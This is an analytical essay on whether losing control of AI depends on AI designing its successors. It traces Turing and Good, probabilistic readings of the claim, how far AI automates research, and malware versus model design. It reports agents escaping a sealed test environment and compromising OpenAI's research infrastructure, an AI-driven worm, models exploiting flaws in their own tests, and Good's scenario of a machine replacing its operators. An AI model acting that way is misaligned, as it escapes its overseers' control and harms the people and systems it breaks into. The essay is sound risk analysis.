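# Does losing control of AI require AI that designs AI?

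## The claim that control is lost when AI designs AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as chatbots and coding agents run on AI models, which companies like OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build by training large programs on large amounts of data. People still decide what each new model should be and whether it is good enough, but they now leave much of the programming to existing models. Much of the debate about whether humans will keep control of AI is about what happens when AI takes over those decisions too. The simplest version of the claim is that people can keep control of AI as long as they design it, but not once AI does.

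Optimists and pessimists both rely on the claim that control is lost when AI designs AI. Optimists reason that AI cannot yet do this, and that it is far harder than writing malware (software made to break into, damage or misuse computers), so loss of control is a long way off. Pessimists regard AI designing AI as the point of no return.

In AI-led design, AI systems do most of the work of proposing, testing and building a new model, with little human direction. In human-led design, people choose the research direction and judge the results, even if AI tools write much of the code. The new model is a successor of the model that helped make it.

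### Turing and Good

The fear that machines will take control is older than the claim that this happens when AI designs AI. Alan Turing's 1951 radio talk *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* described a fairly simple machine that would learn as a child does. It would have a memory, an index of past choices and their results, and two keys that a schoolmaster could use to signal pleasure and pain. Turing expected that once such machines could think, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control".

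Turing's argument does not involve a machine designing another machine. The nearest he comes is a remark that a well-educated machine would probably investigate its own rule for making choices, and he adds that cruder rules would probably be enough. He also did not treat loss of control as certain. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes another remark of Turing's from 1951, that people might keep the machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments" but would still feel humbled as a species.

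The idea of machines that build better machines arose separately. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments, lukeprog (2012) finds an incomplete version of it in the mathematician John von Neumann's lectures of 1949. Von Neumann said that automata above a certain level of complexity could produce automata more complex than themselves, and that the process could become "explosive". The British statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1959 that people could put a good enough machine to work on designing a better one. His best-known version, quoted below, is in Good (1966), an essay that many writers date to 1965.

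1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass every intellectual activity of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is thus "the last invention that man need ever make", on condition that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

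The first three steps are close to true by definition. The fourth needs a further assumption, because a better designer may also face harder design problems, and the definition of ultraintelligence doesn't guarantee that each improvement makes the next one achievable.

The fifth step is the only one about control, and its condition applies to the first machine, which people build. If that machine is docile, it explains how to keep it under control. If it isn't, people are in trouble before it has designed anything. So the usual source for the claim places the decisive moment while people are still leading the design. According to an article in Gizmodo, people who quote the passage tend to leave out the condition. They also tend to leave out the essay's opening sentence, in which Good says that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

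Good's other writings also complicate this claim. Good (1962) noticed that a selfish machine might not want to design a much better replacement for itself, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. In a 1970 passage that lukeprog reproduces, Good explained why an off switch might fail. The machine could recommend its own operators, recommend that they be well paid, and later replace them with robots. The machine would have to be very clever to do this, but it would not need to design a successor.

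### "Loss of control" and "recursive self-improvement"

Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside human control and people have no clear way to regain it. This could happen because AI systems actively undermine the people trying to restrain them, or because people hand over decisions bit by bit until they cannot take them back. If an AI system acts outside its permitted limits but people can still stop it and repair the damage, that is a containment failure. The July 2026 attack on the AI software platform Hugging Face was a containment failure. CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?* recounts how OpenAI's agents escaped a supposedly sealed test environment in that attack. Neither definition mentions who designed the AI, so anyone who ties loss of control to AI-led design has to argue for the connection.

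Recursive self-improvement has a less settled meaning. In the strict sense, it is a repeated cycle in which each AI model helps build a better one, which is then better at building the next. The law professor Jonathan Zittrain, interviewed in the Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?*, compares it to asking an AI for a child, then asking the child for a child. The same article quotes Anthropic's summary, an "AI system capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor".

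Yet Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has used "recursive self-improvement" to describe AI's growing part in building the next generation of AI, and wrote that this "is starting to happen across the industry". *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes the passage. Recursive self-improvement has already begun in Amodei's sense of the term, but is still in the future in Anthropic's summary. People can therefore agree on every fact about what AI does inside a company and still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement is happening there.

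Researchers have tried to define recursive self-improvement more precisely, but their definitions differ. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of the field, sorts the work into four categories and grades each by how far it closes the loop. Bounded self-refinement, such as a model training on its own answers where a program can check them, falls well short of an open-ended cycle. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) distinguishes the products of research from the research process. An AI agent that writes faster code for the chips used in training has improved a product, but the process that found the improvement is no more efficient than before. Amodei's usage would presumably include that agent, while the stricter usage would include it only if it also made itself or its successors better at research.

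### Four readings of the claim

Let L stand for loss of control within a stated period, and D for AI-led design arriving first. The claim that control is lost when AI designs AI may mean any of four things.

The optimist needs AI-led design (D) to be a precondition for loss of control (L), so that P(L | not D) = 0. One workable route to loss of control through AI that people designed would refute this claim. A containment failure, however alarming, would not refute it, though it might reveal part of such a route. Years without incident would not prove the claim either, because a small probability can look the same as zero for a long time.

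The pessimist's version of the claim is that AI-led design guarantees a loss of control, P(L | D) = 1. It would be refuted if AI-led design arrived and people kept control to the end of a stated period. Without a stated period, a believer could always reply that the loss is still to come. Good's docility condition conflicts with the guarantee because it allows for an intelligence explosion that leaves people in charge. The guarantee is also logically independent of the precondition, so a person can hold that only AI-led design could lead to a loss of control and that it probably won't.

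A more modest claim is that loss of control is more likely with AI-led design than without it (P(L | D) > P(L | not D)). Evidence that AI-led design left the risk unchanged or reduced it would count against this claim. AI-led design might reduce the risk if automated researchers advanced safety methods faster than capabilities.

However, highly capable AI could cause both AI-led design and loss of control. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 40% chance that AI becomes highly capable, that AI-led design follows in three quarters of those cases, and that control is lost in a fifth of them whoever does the designing. If AI stays weak, neither event happens. The probability of losing control is then 20% with AI-led design, P(L | D), and about 3% without it, P(L | not D), even though AI-led design adds nothing to the danger. Anyone who wants to restrict AI-led design on safety grounds needs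 to show that it causes some of the risk, which does not follow from the inequality alone.

The last reading is that AI-led design is a warning sign because it marks the point at which existing safeguards stop working. This reading is wrong if the checks made for human-led design still work afterwards, for instance if reviewers still catch flaws that testers plant in the code. It is also wrong if the checks fail well beforehand, because the warning then comes too late to be useful. Bodkin and colleagues give a reason to worry about this, arguing that the volume of AI output may overwhelm human reviewers long before any of it exceeds what an expert could understand.

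How much comfort the optimist can draw from all this depends on a standard identity:

P(L) = P(L | D) × P(D) + P(L | not D) × P(not D)

If losing control strictly requires AI-led design, the second term is zero and the total risk cannot exceed P(D). But if AI-led design is unlikely, even a small P(L | not D) can account for much of the risk. Suppose P(D) is 5%, P(L | D) is 20% and P(L | not D) is 1%. Each term is then about one percentage point, so about half the risk comes from cases without AI-led design. The lower someone's estimate of P(D), the larger the share of the risk that comes from the second term.

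A "realistic" precondition must also be attainable. In the identity, this means that P(D) is above zero with the knowledge and computing power that people could have within the period. If AI-led design were out of reach, calling it a precondition for losing control would imply that control could not be lost.

### Who holds which reading

François Chollet, an AI researcher and well-known sceptic, comes close to claiming that control can be lost only if AI designs AI. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) names him among critics who argue that constraints on recursive improvement, or diminishing returns from it, prevent the rapid emergence of systems beyond human comprehension and control. Their argument is reassuring about control in general only if such systems could not arise in any other way.

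Other doubters cite obstacles that would exist whether a person or a machine had designed the AI. CBS News asked researchers whether AI could take over the internet, a possibility that Amodei had raised. Vishal Misra of Columbia University pointed to the variety of the network's equipment and software: "There is no central switch to flip". John Thickstun of Cornell University said rogue agents would need scarce chips, and human help to obtain them. A more capable AI might overcome both obstacles more easily.

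Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, dispute a requirement similar to AI that designs AI. They argue that control can be inadequate even if AI does not surpass humans in every domain, because more limited systems can cause serious difficulty when people deploy them at scale or connect them to consequential decisions. Their argument is conceptual and does not estimate likelihood. Inadequate control is also a weaker condition than irrecoverable loss of control, so the argument identifies a possible way to reach that loss without showing that it would happen.

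Fewer people claim that AI designing AI guarantees a loss of control than the public mood might suggest. Matt Chessen of RAND, an American research institute, told CBS News that "AI will outsmart us, outmaneuver us", but he was talking about how capable AI will be and said nothing about who builds it. When the Harvard Gazette suggested to Zittrain that self-improving AI would be irreversible, he replied that there might be ways to reverse course. He doubted that people would choose to use them, given what cheap superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) could offer, and he thought such a system could outwit us anyway. But he added that an argument that makes the machine unbeatable by definition may be assuming its conclusion.

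Field and colleagues interviewed researchers about automated AI research, which gives a rough count of how many hold the risk-factor reading. They invited 182 researchers, and 25 agreed. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had done so before, nine were academics, and five came from the wider industry and nonprofits. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each.

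According to the abstract, 20 of the 25 participants identified the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. The most common reason, raised in 18 interviews, was that it would amplify every other danger. "It just speeds up other threat models," one nonprofit researcher said. In 17 interviews, participants raised the fear that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. Only two participants clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement, but participants raised technical doubts about explosive growth in 16 interviews. People at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw obstacles that would require conceptual breakthroughs.

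The interviewees disagreed about "red lines", limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments if crossed. Their disagreement matters for the warning-sign reading because a sign is only useful if someone can recognise it. A forecasting researcher complained that the more concrete a red line becomes, the more "decoupled" it gets from the danger it represents. A benchmark score, for example, is easy to check but may have little to do with whether people still direct the research.

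The sample was not random, and about six in seven of the people invited did not take part. The researchers found some participants by searching for authors who had written about recursive self-improvement, and others through personal recommendations and contacts from an AI safety training programme that also funded the study. One person devised the categories for the answers, and the AI model Claude sorted the answers shown in the charts. Bodkin and colleagues count 14 of 25 participants in the risk chart who ranked automated research as a serious or primary risk, while the abstract gives 20. It is therefore safe to say that most participants ranked it this way, but not that four in five did. The interviews also predate the 2026 models and the research speed-up that AI companies now report.

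The larger problem is that the interviewers asked which risks automated research would bring and how these compared with other AI risks, but not whether people could lose control of AI without it. The answers therefore give some support to the view that automated research raises the risk of losing control, but they can't show whether losing control requires it. Even that support is weaker than it looks, because participants were told that automated research meant AI "able to meaningfully contribute to the development of frontier AI models" (the most advanced ones). A coding assistant working under close human direction could fit that definition, so some of the worry in those 25 interviews may be about AI development that humans still lead.

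## The steps of building a new AI model and who does them

To build a frontier model, a company has to choose what to investigate, find methods and data, try them out cheaply, train the model at great expense, test it and decide whether to release it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides this work into engineering (writing code, setting up the computers and overseeing training) and research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and working out what to try next). By late 2026, AI did much of the engineering and some of the research, but people still made most of the choices about direction.

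### From research question to release

The table lists the steps in their usual order, though teams run many of them at once and often return to earlier ones. "Compute" is the computer processing used to train, test or run AI models.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | How people judge success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a research question | Weaknesses of current models, ideas, a budget | A problem to work on | By experience and argument; the answer may take months |
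| Devising an algorithm or architecture | The question, earlier research | A new training method or model structure | Whether it beats the old one at the same cost |
| Gathering or generating data | Text, code, images, examples by people and AI | A cleaned training set | Whether a small model learns more from it |
| Small-scale experiments | Candidate methods and data, a little compute | Evidence about which ideas to scale up | Scores on a fixed test, and whether gains hold in bigger models |
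| Main training run | The winning ideas, the full data, a vast amount of compute | A raw model that predicts text | How far its predictions are off |
| Reinforcement learning | The raw model, tasks, a way to score attempts | A model that follows instructions and completes tasks | Scores on the tasks, and checks for cheating |
| Evaluation | The trained model, new tasks | A picture of what it can do | Whether the scores match real use |
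| Safety testing | The trained model, attempts to misuse or provoke it | A list of dangers and needed safeguards | Whether the tests would have exposed a danger |
| Release decision | Test results, safeguards, business and legal concerns | Release, limited release, delay or cancellation | By what happens afterwards |

AI seems to do least in choosing research questions, and nobody can check in advance whether a question is good. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI sorted the output of its researchers' coding agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step programming tasks) by the kind of research work it served. Output in every category grew between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the total. This measure is crude, because a decision that redirects a whole team may take one sentence, while the code to carry it out may take thousands of lines.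 But OpenAI also says explicitly that people still set its research priorities.

An algorithm here is the procedure by which a model learns or runs, and an architecture is the arrangement of calculations inside it. All current frontier models use the Transformer architecture. Anthropic points out that ideas as important as the Transformer come years apart, and that most progress in between comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. AI can already do much of that routine work, and it has also found some new algorithms.

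In the data step, developers use existing models to filter documents, write practice problems and grade sample answers. A model can therefore influence the next one without writing any of its code.

Full training runs are so expensive that researchers try their ideas on small models first, and AI has become extremely good at one part of this work, making the training code run faster. In a test that Anthropic repeats with each new model, Claude is given code that trains a small AI model and asked to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The 52-times figure depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and Anthropic warns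 against reading it as a speed-up of real training. The comparison between models is more informative. People had set the goal and the checks beforehand, so Claude only had to rewrite the code, time it and try again.

In the main training run, or pretraining, the model learns to predict text from an enormous dataset. Researchers track its "loss", a measure of prediction error that falls as the model improves. They can also use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Loss is an unusually clear measure of progress, but training can still fail for mundane reasons. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and very little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure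 debugging option responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic says this work would normally take two to three days.

A freshly pretrained model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Kaplan writes that this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and be helpful, honest and harmless, among other things. A program can grade code by running it, but honesty is much harder to score, and developers often use another AI model to grade it. People write the standards, but an existing model may then score thousands of its successor's attempts against them.

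Companies also use AI to grade AI after training. Anthropic reported that Claude succeeded at 76% of its staff's most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, as judged by another Claude. Safety testing is harder to grade than coding, because a model that does nothing dangerous in a test might still do so with a different prompt. It also competes with other work for compute. According to Mint's article *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 6% of Anthropic's compute for AI research and development went to safety work of all kinds in a sample week in July 2026. Anthropic notes that some safety research relies more on human expertise than on compute, so safety's share of the total effort may be larger.

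AI can assemble the evidence for a release, but people make the decision. OpenAI says its staff decide whether to "scale, pause, or deploy" a system.

### What "leads" means in Anthropic's index

Anthropic introduced its R&D Automation Index in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, to estimate AI's share of all this work. The index uses a scale from the research institute Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which lists more than sixty tasks in AI development and rates how far current AI automates each one.

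| Level | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0, not used | Nothing | Everything |
| 1, marginal | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing | Work much as before |
| 2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drive most of it and review everything |
| 3, collaborates | Large chunks of the task | Direct closely, make the decisions, join the pieces |
| 4, leads | Most of the task, from a high-level request | Supervise, correct course and approve the output |
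| 5, autonomous | The whole task | Little or nothing |

Anthropic applied the scale to records of its own work, including Slack messages. Mint reported that 26% of the work was at level 4 in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% was at level 3 or above, and none had reached level 5.

The 26% at level 4 does not mean that AI-led design is 26% complete. "Leads" is a generous word for level 4, because a person still sets the task, corrects its course and approves the result, and most people would say that person is leading. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* uses an even stronger verb, "drives", for the same figure. The 26% is also a share of the work, not of the influence over the new model. Claude could complete a quarter of all tasks from high-level requests without choosing any of the questions that those tasks serve.

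Anthropic's own models made the ratings. Business Today, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, reports that the company acknowledged the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. A model might overstate how much other copies of itself contributed. Written records may also miss the thinking that people do away from their keyboards, which would inflate AI's share further. Neither bias easily explains a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months if the method stayed the same. But so much of the work is at level 3 that a modest change in how closely staff supervise Claude could move many tasks to level 4.

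Work records have an advantage over surveys, because people's estimates of how much work they can delegate are hard to check. In an August 2025 survey of Anthropic employees, most said they could "fully delegate" between 0 and 20% of their work. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR's reasons included the survey's small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions.

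### Lines of code and OpenAI's "research intern"

As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, but their estimate also covers scripts and experimental code.

The 80% is about three times the share of work that Claude "leads", but the two figures are compatible. If an engineer spends a morning working out what is wrong and Claude then writes the fix in a minute, Claude has written all of the code but done little of the thinking. AI also makes it easy to write code that nobody would otherwise have bothered with. A 2025 post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gave this as the reason for its guess that engineers would probably be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code. The guess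 predates the 2026 models, but the point about low-value code still applies.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had achieved its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which it says would also "work under human supervision". Whether that system amounted to AI-led design would depend on how much the supervisors actually decided.

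The intern often needs help. OpenAI looked at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours and found that, over six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful ones. This figure doesn't measure how much help the agents needed, since a one-word clarification and a rescue both count as interventions. It also leaves out failed tasks. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded those with an uncertain outcome.

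Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has come to need less human help, according to the company's own figures. Anthropic employees intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

OpenAI also calculated that, by mid-August 2026, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Ten agents that pursue the same bad idea for a day add ten workdays to the count, so the figure doesn't show that agents do three quarters of the research.

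### Engineering and research judgement

An intern carries out well-defined tasks, but a researcher also has to decide what is worth doing and which results to believe. Anthropic reports that Claude can already match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that it still falls well short of them at choosing goals.

Bad judgement is also harder to spot than bad engineering. Engineering mistakes tend to show up quickly, because the program crashes or a test fails. But if a researcher runs the wrong comparison or reads too much into a small effect, the paper is no good even though the code works.

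In a project that Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude-powered agents took on something closer to a researcher's whole job, proposing the hypotheses, designing every experiment and sharing their findings with one another. The question was roughly whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In around a week, two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between how well the weak supervisor did alone and how well the strong model did when it trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97%, using 800 cumulative hours and roughly $18,000 of compute.

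But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, so the agents could always measure their progress. The result also did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. A method can score very well on the measure researchers picked without being the discovery they wanted, so someone has to check whether it is.

Anthropic has tried to test this kind of judgement directly. Its researchers went through real working sessions from early 2026 and found 129 moments when a person took an unproductive detour. They showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked what to do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared the model's suggestion with the person's choice. It rated the suggestion from Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, as better 51% of the time. For Mythos Preview, in April 2026, the figure was 64%.

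These numbers make the models look better than they are, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the person had gone wrong. At 127 other moments, when the person's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. A researcher at work doesn't know which kind of moment it is, so one who always followed the model would avoid some detours but abandon many good ideas. The test does show improvement between models on the same cases.

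People disagree about how much the remaining gap matters. Anthropic argues that most progress is incremental and that "research taste" may be another skill that AI lacks for a while and then acquires. It also admits that nobody knows whether today's training methods can produce that skill. The agents' record so far fits either outcome. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to a summary by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

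### AlphaEvolve and the value of an automatic score

None of this means that AI can only carry out other people's ideas. AlphaEvolve, a system that Google DeepMind announced in 2025, finds new algorithms, provided that a computer can score them. It works in a loop:

1. A person supplies a starting program and a second program, the evaluator, that scores any candidate solution.
2. Google's Gemini models propose changes to the starting program.
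3. The evaluator runs each changed version and scores it.
4. The system stores promising versions and gives some of them to Gemini as the basis for further changes.

Most of the proposals can be bad, because the evaluator can discard them with little computation. One that passed was a way to multiply two 4-by-4 grids of complex numbers in 48 multiplications. The best previous general method, which applied Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm twice, needed 49. AlphaEvolve also found a faster way to organise a calculation used in training Gemini, which cut Gemini's total training time by about 1%. This is a small example of an AI model improving the process that makes its successors.

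Later in 2025, a group of mathematicians including Terence Tao tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on most of them and beat it on several. The mathematicians had to write their evaluators carefully, because the search would exploit any loophole in the scoring.

The method works for the parts of AI development that people can score automatically and reliably, such as making code faster or lowering a small model's loss. Malware can often be scored this way too, because a break-in either works or it doesn't. It is much harder to write an evaluator for whether a research question is worth a year's work, or whether a small model's gain will hold in a model a thousand times larger. The second question does get a definite answer, but only after someone pays to train the larger model.

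### What people still supply

People still set most of the goals. Even in the projects where agents did best, a person chose the problem and decided what would count as solving it. At level 5 of Anthropic's scale, an AI system would identify the problem on its own, work out what to do, then build, test and deploy the solution. Anthropic has not found this happening in any area of its research that it has measured.

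People also judge the results, but AI has begun to help. Claude now produces code faster than Anthropic's engineers can review it, and an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes before they enter the codebase. Anthropic tested the reviewer on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Engineers still have the final say, but their approval is a weaker check if they approve more code than they can read.

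Companies still control the compute and decide what work is permitted. On July 20, 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service used for training and then restored it with heavy restrictions. On August 7, it imposed further limits on Astra, its most capable model, because of early evidence that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. In the following week, the chips allotted to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. But researchers moved much of their work to other models, whose allocation rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. OpenAI had withdrawn permission for work on one model without much reducing the total compute it used for reinforcement learning.

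## Why designing AI may be harder than designing malware

The optimists' comparison between designing AI and writing malware doesn't seem to have a well-known author or a standard published version, but the argument behind it has roughly five steps:

1. AI systems can already write working malware and carry out long cyberattacks.
2. Designing a better AI model is much harder than that.
3. AI masters harder tasks later than easier ones.
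4. AI-led design is therefore still a long way off.
5. People cannot lose control of AI before AI-led design arrives, so loss of control is a long way off too.

The fifth step assumes that losing control requires AI-led design, but the first four steps don't depend on that assumption. People rarely state the third step, but the argument fails without it, because machines may learn to do a task early even if it is hard for people.

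Designing malware and designing AI both range widely in difficulty. Malware can be a short script that deletes files, or a worm, which copies itself from computer to computer and has to break into each one. AI design ranges from making small adjustments to an existing model to building a frontier model from scratch. The fair comparison is between demanding malware and a frontier model, because nobody expects a small improvement to a simple system, such as a spam filter, to lead to a loss of control.

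### Six differences between the tasks

| | Writing malware | Designing a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| How soon and how clearly a trial shows success | Often within minutes, and the program either gets in or it doesn't | Hours or days for a small experiment and far longer for a full training run; gains may be hard to tell from chance |
| What a trial costs | Very little, on an ordinary computer | Hundreds of dollars for a small experiment, a fortune for a full run |
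| Whether one success is enough | Often, since an attacker may need only one way in | No, since a gain has to hold at full scale and alongside other changes |
| Physical inputs | A computer and a network connection | Huge numbers of AI chips, and the buildings and electricity to run them |
| Whether an opponent adapts | Yes, defenders fix flaws and watch for intruders | No, although a model may learn to exploit flaws in its own tests |
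| Whether success makes the next attempt easier | Somewhat, until defenders catch up | Perhaps a great deal, if the new model is a better designer |

The optimist can argue that malware is easier to design because feedback is quick, trials are cheap, a single success is valuable and the equipment needed is modest. AI design has the advantage of facing no opponent. The last row could go either way, because a better model may help to design the next one, but the next improvement may be harder to find.

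A single success counts for less in AI design than in malware design because a model has to do thousands of different things. A change that improves a model's mathematics might make its writing worse, or might stop working when researchers combine it with another change. According to OpenAI, capabilities advance only when all the steps of research go right together, and a failure at any step can hold up the others.

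Some improvements are also hard to recognise. The essay *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues that automated researchers could not judge success at tasks that they do not yet understand. To build a model that is better at negotiating contracts, for example, they would need a way to tell a good negotiation from a bad one, and AI companies may have little data on that. The essay disputes the idea that automated research would quickly produce AI that is superhuman at everything. Its argument applies less to AI that only gets better at AI research, because the companies have plenty of data on that.

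### The cost of ten thousand trials

The cost and speed of feedback matter a lot. For example, if each test took one minute, a malware author could try 10,000 versions of a program on one computer in about a week.

Now suppose that an AI developer wants to try 10,000 ideas for training a model, and that each experiment takes one day on eight AI chips. Each experiment would use 192 chip-hours, and the whole set would use 1.92 million. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, assumes that running a chip costs about $2 an hour. At that price, each experiment would cost $384 and the whole set would cost $3.84 million. The developer would need about 11,500 chips to finish within a week, and would take 27 years with only eight.

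The best idea in small experiments may not be the best at full scale. Anthropic's agents had a similar problem when their method for supervising a stronger model did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

The example uses easy cases of both malware design and AI design. A real attack may take hours to attempt, and a failed attempt may alert the defenders. Training a frontier model takes far more computation than one day on eight chips.

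A researcher who could correctly dismiss nine out of ten ideas without testing them would save almost $3.5 million in this example. This is one reason research judgement matters much more in AI design than in malware design, where it is often cheaper to try everything.

### How far AI has got with cyberattacks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Attacking it takes 32 steps, from looking around to taking over the whole network, and AISI estimates that people would need about 20 hours to complete them. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. Each attempt could use up to 100 million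 tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

A month later, AISI published results for a newer version of Mythos Preview in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. That version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. Ten attempts each are too few to conclude much from that difference. But the newer version also finished Cooling Tower, a second simulated network that no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

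Both networks were easier targets than a well-run company's. They had no active defenders, the models started with access to the network, and actions that would normally set off an alarm had no consequences. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems, but AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against good defences. The Hugging Face attack in July showed that agents could also break into a real company's systems.

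AISI's test measures breaking in, which may require little new malware. A prototype worm from the University of Toronto is closer to the optimist's example. Ordinary worms carry fixed instructions for exploiting particular flaws, but this one carries an AI model that works out how to get into each machine it reaches. Goldman (2026) reports in *A new AI powered computer worm could prove to be the stuff of cybersecurity nightmares* that the worm exploited nearly three-quarters of a simulated company network in a week with no human involvement.

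The researchers ran the worm on an isolated virtual network of Linux, Windows and smaller connected devices, which they had given common security flaws. They report on the CleverHans blog that the worm needs only an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) small enough to run on a single AI chip. The experiment is strong evidence that AI can carry out an attack without supervision, but weaker evidence that AI can design malware, because people built the worm and the model supplied the reasoning inside it.

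### How far AI has got with AI research

Anthropic's training-code task is the part of AI research most like writing an exploit, because the new code either runs faster and passes the checks or it doesn't. Claude's average speed-up on the task rose from about 3 times to about 52 times in a year.

If that gain applied to the invented example, the 10,000 experiments would cost about $74,000 instead of $3.84 million. But real training would not speed up by that much, as Anthropic cautions, and even with faster code the researcher would still have to choose from the same 10,000 ideas.

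OpenAI's records of its researchers' everyday work suggest that AI is much less reliable outside such tests. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam examined the company's September figures. Without help, OpenAI's agents completed only 86% of even those tasks that would have taken a person less than 15 minutes. Naam estimated that the agents reached 80% success on tasks of roughly 15 minutes, averaged over January to July 2026, and the figure for July alone was similar.

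On METR's benchmark of software tasks, by contrast, Mythos Preview reached 80% success on tasks of about three hours. Naam concludes that real AI research is at least ten times harder for AI than benchmarks and forecasts imply. In November he updated his estimates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using newer data from OpenAI and a similar chart from Google. He estimated that AI reached 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for unclear tasks and faulty tools.

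Naam is right that benchmarks make AI look more capable than it is, but his comparison probably exaggerates the effect. METR's task lengths are based on how long a generally skilled programmer would take, and Naam notes that an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates are closer to an expert's time, METR's three hours might correspond to as little as 18 minutes. Naam replies that the gap is much larger than tenfold, about 33-fold for OpenAI, but he gets that number by estimating newer models' benchmark performance from their general capability scores. The gap between METR's measured three hours and OpenAI's 15 minutes is only twelvefold.

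The 80% threshold also hides some of the progress. In November, OpenAI reported that between March and October its agents' unaided success rate had risen from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A 50% threshold would therefore put the task length nearer two hours than 15 minutes. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) points out that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers hand over.

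Much of the reason AI looks far better at hacking than at AI research may be that its hacking was measured on tidy tests and its research on messy daily work. In AISI's separate set of shorter cyber tasks, Mythos Preview completed all six that AISI expected to take eight hours or more, and did so on every attempt. Those tasks were self-contained and had clear answers. AI also manages tasks of several hours on METR's software benchmark, which has nothing to do with malware. A fair comparison would need records of how often AI succeeds at the everyday requests of professional hackers, and nobody seems to have published any.

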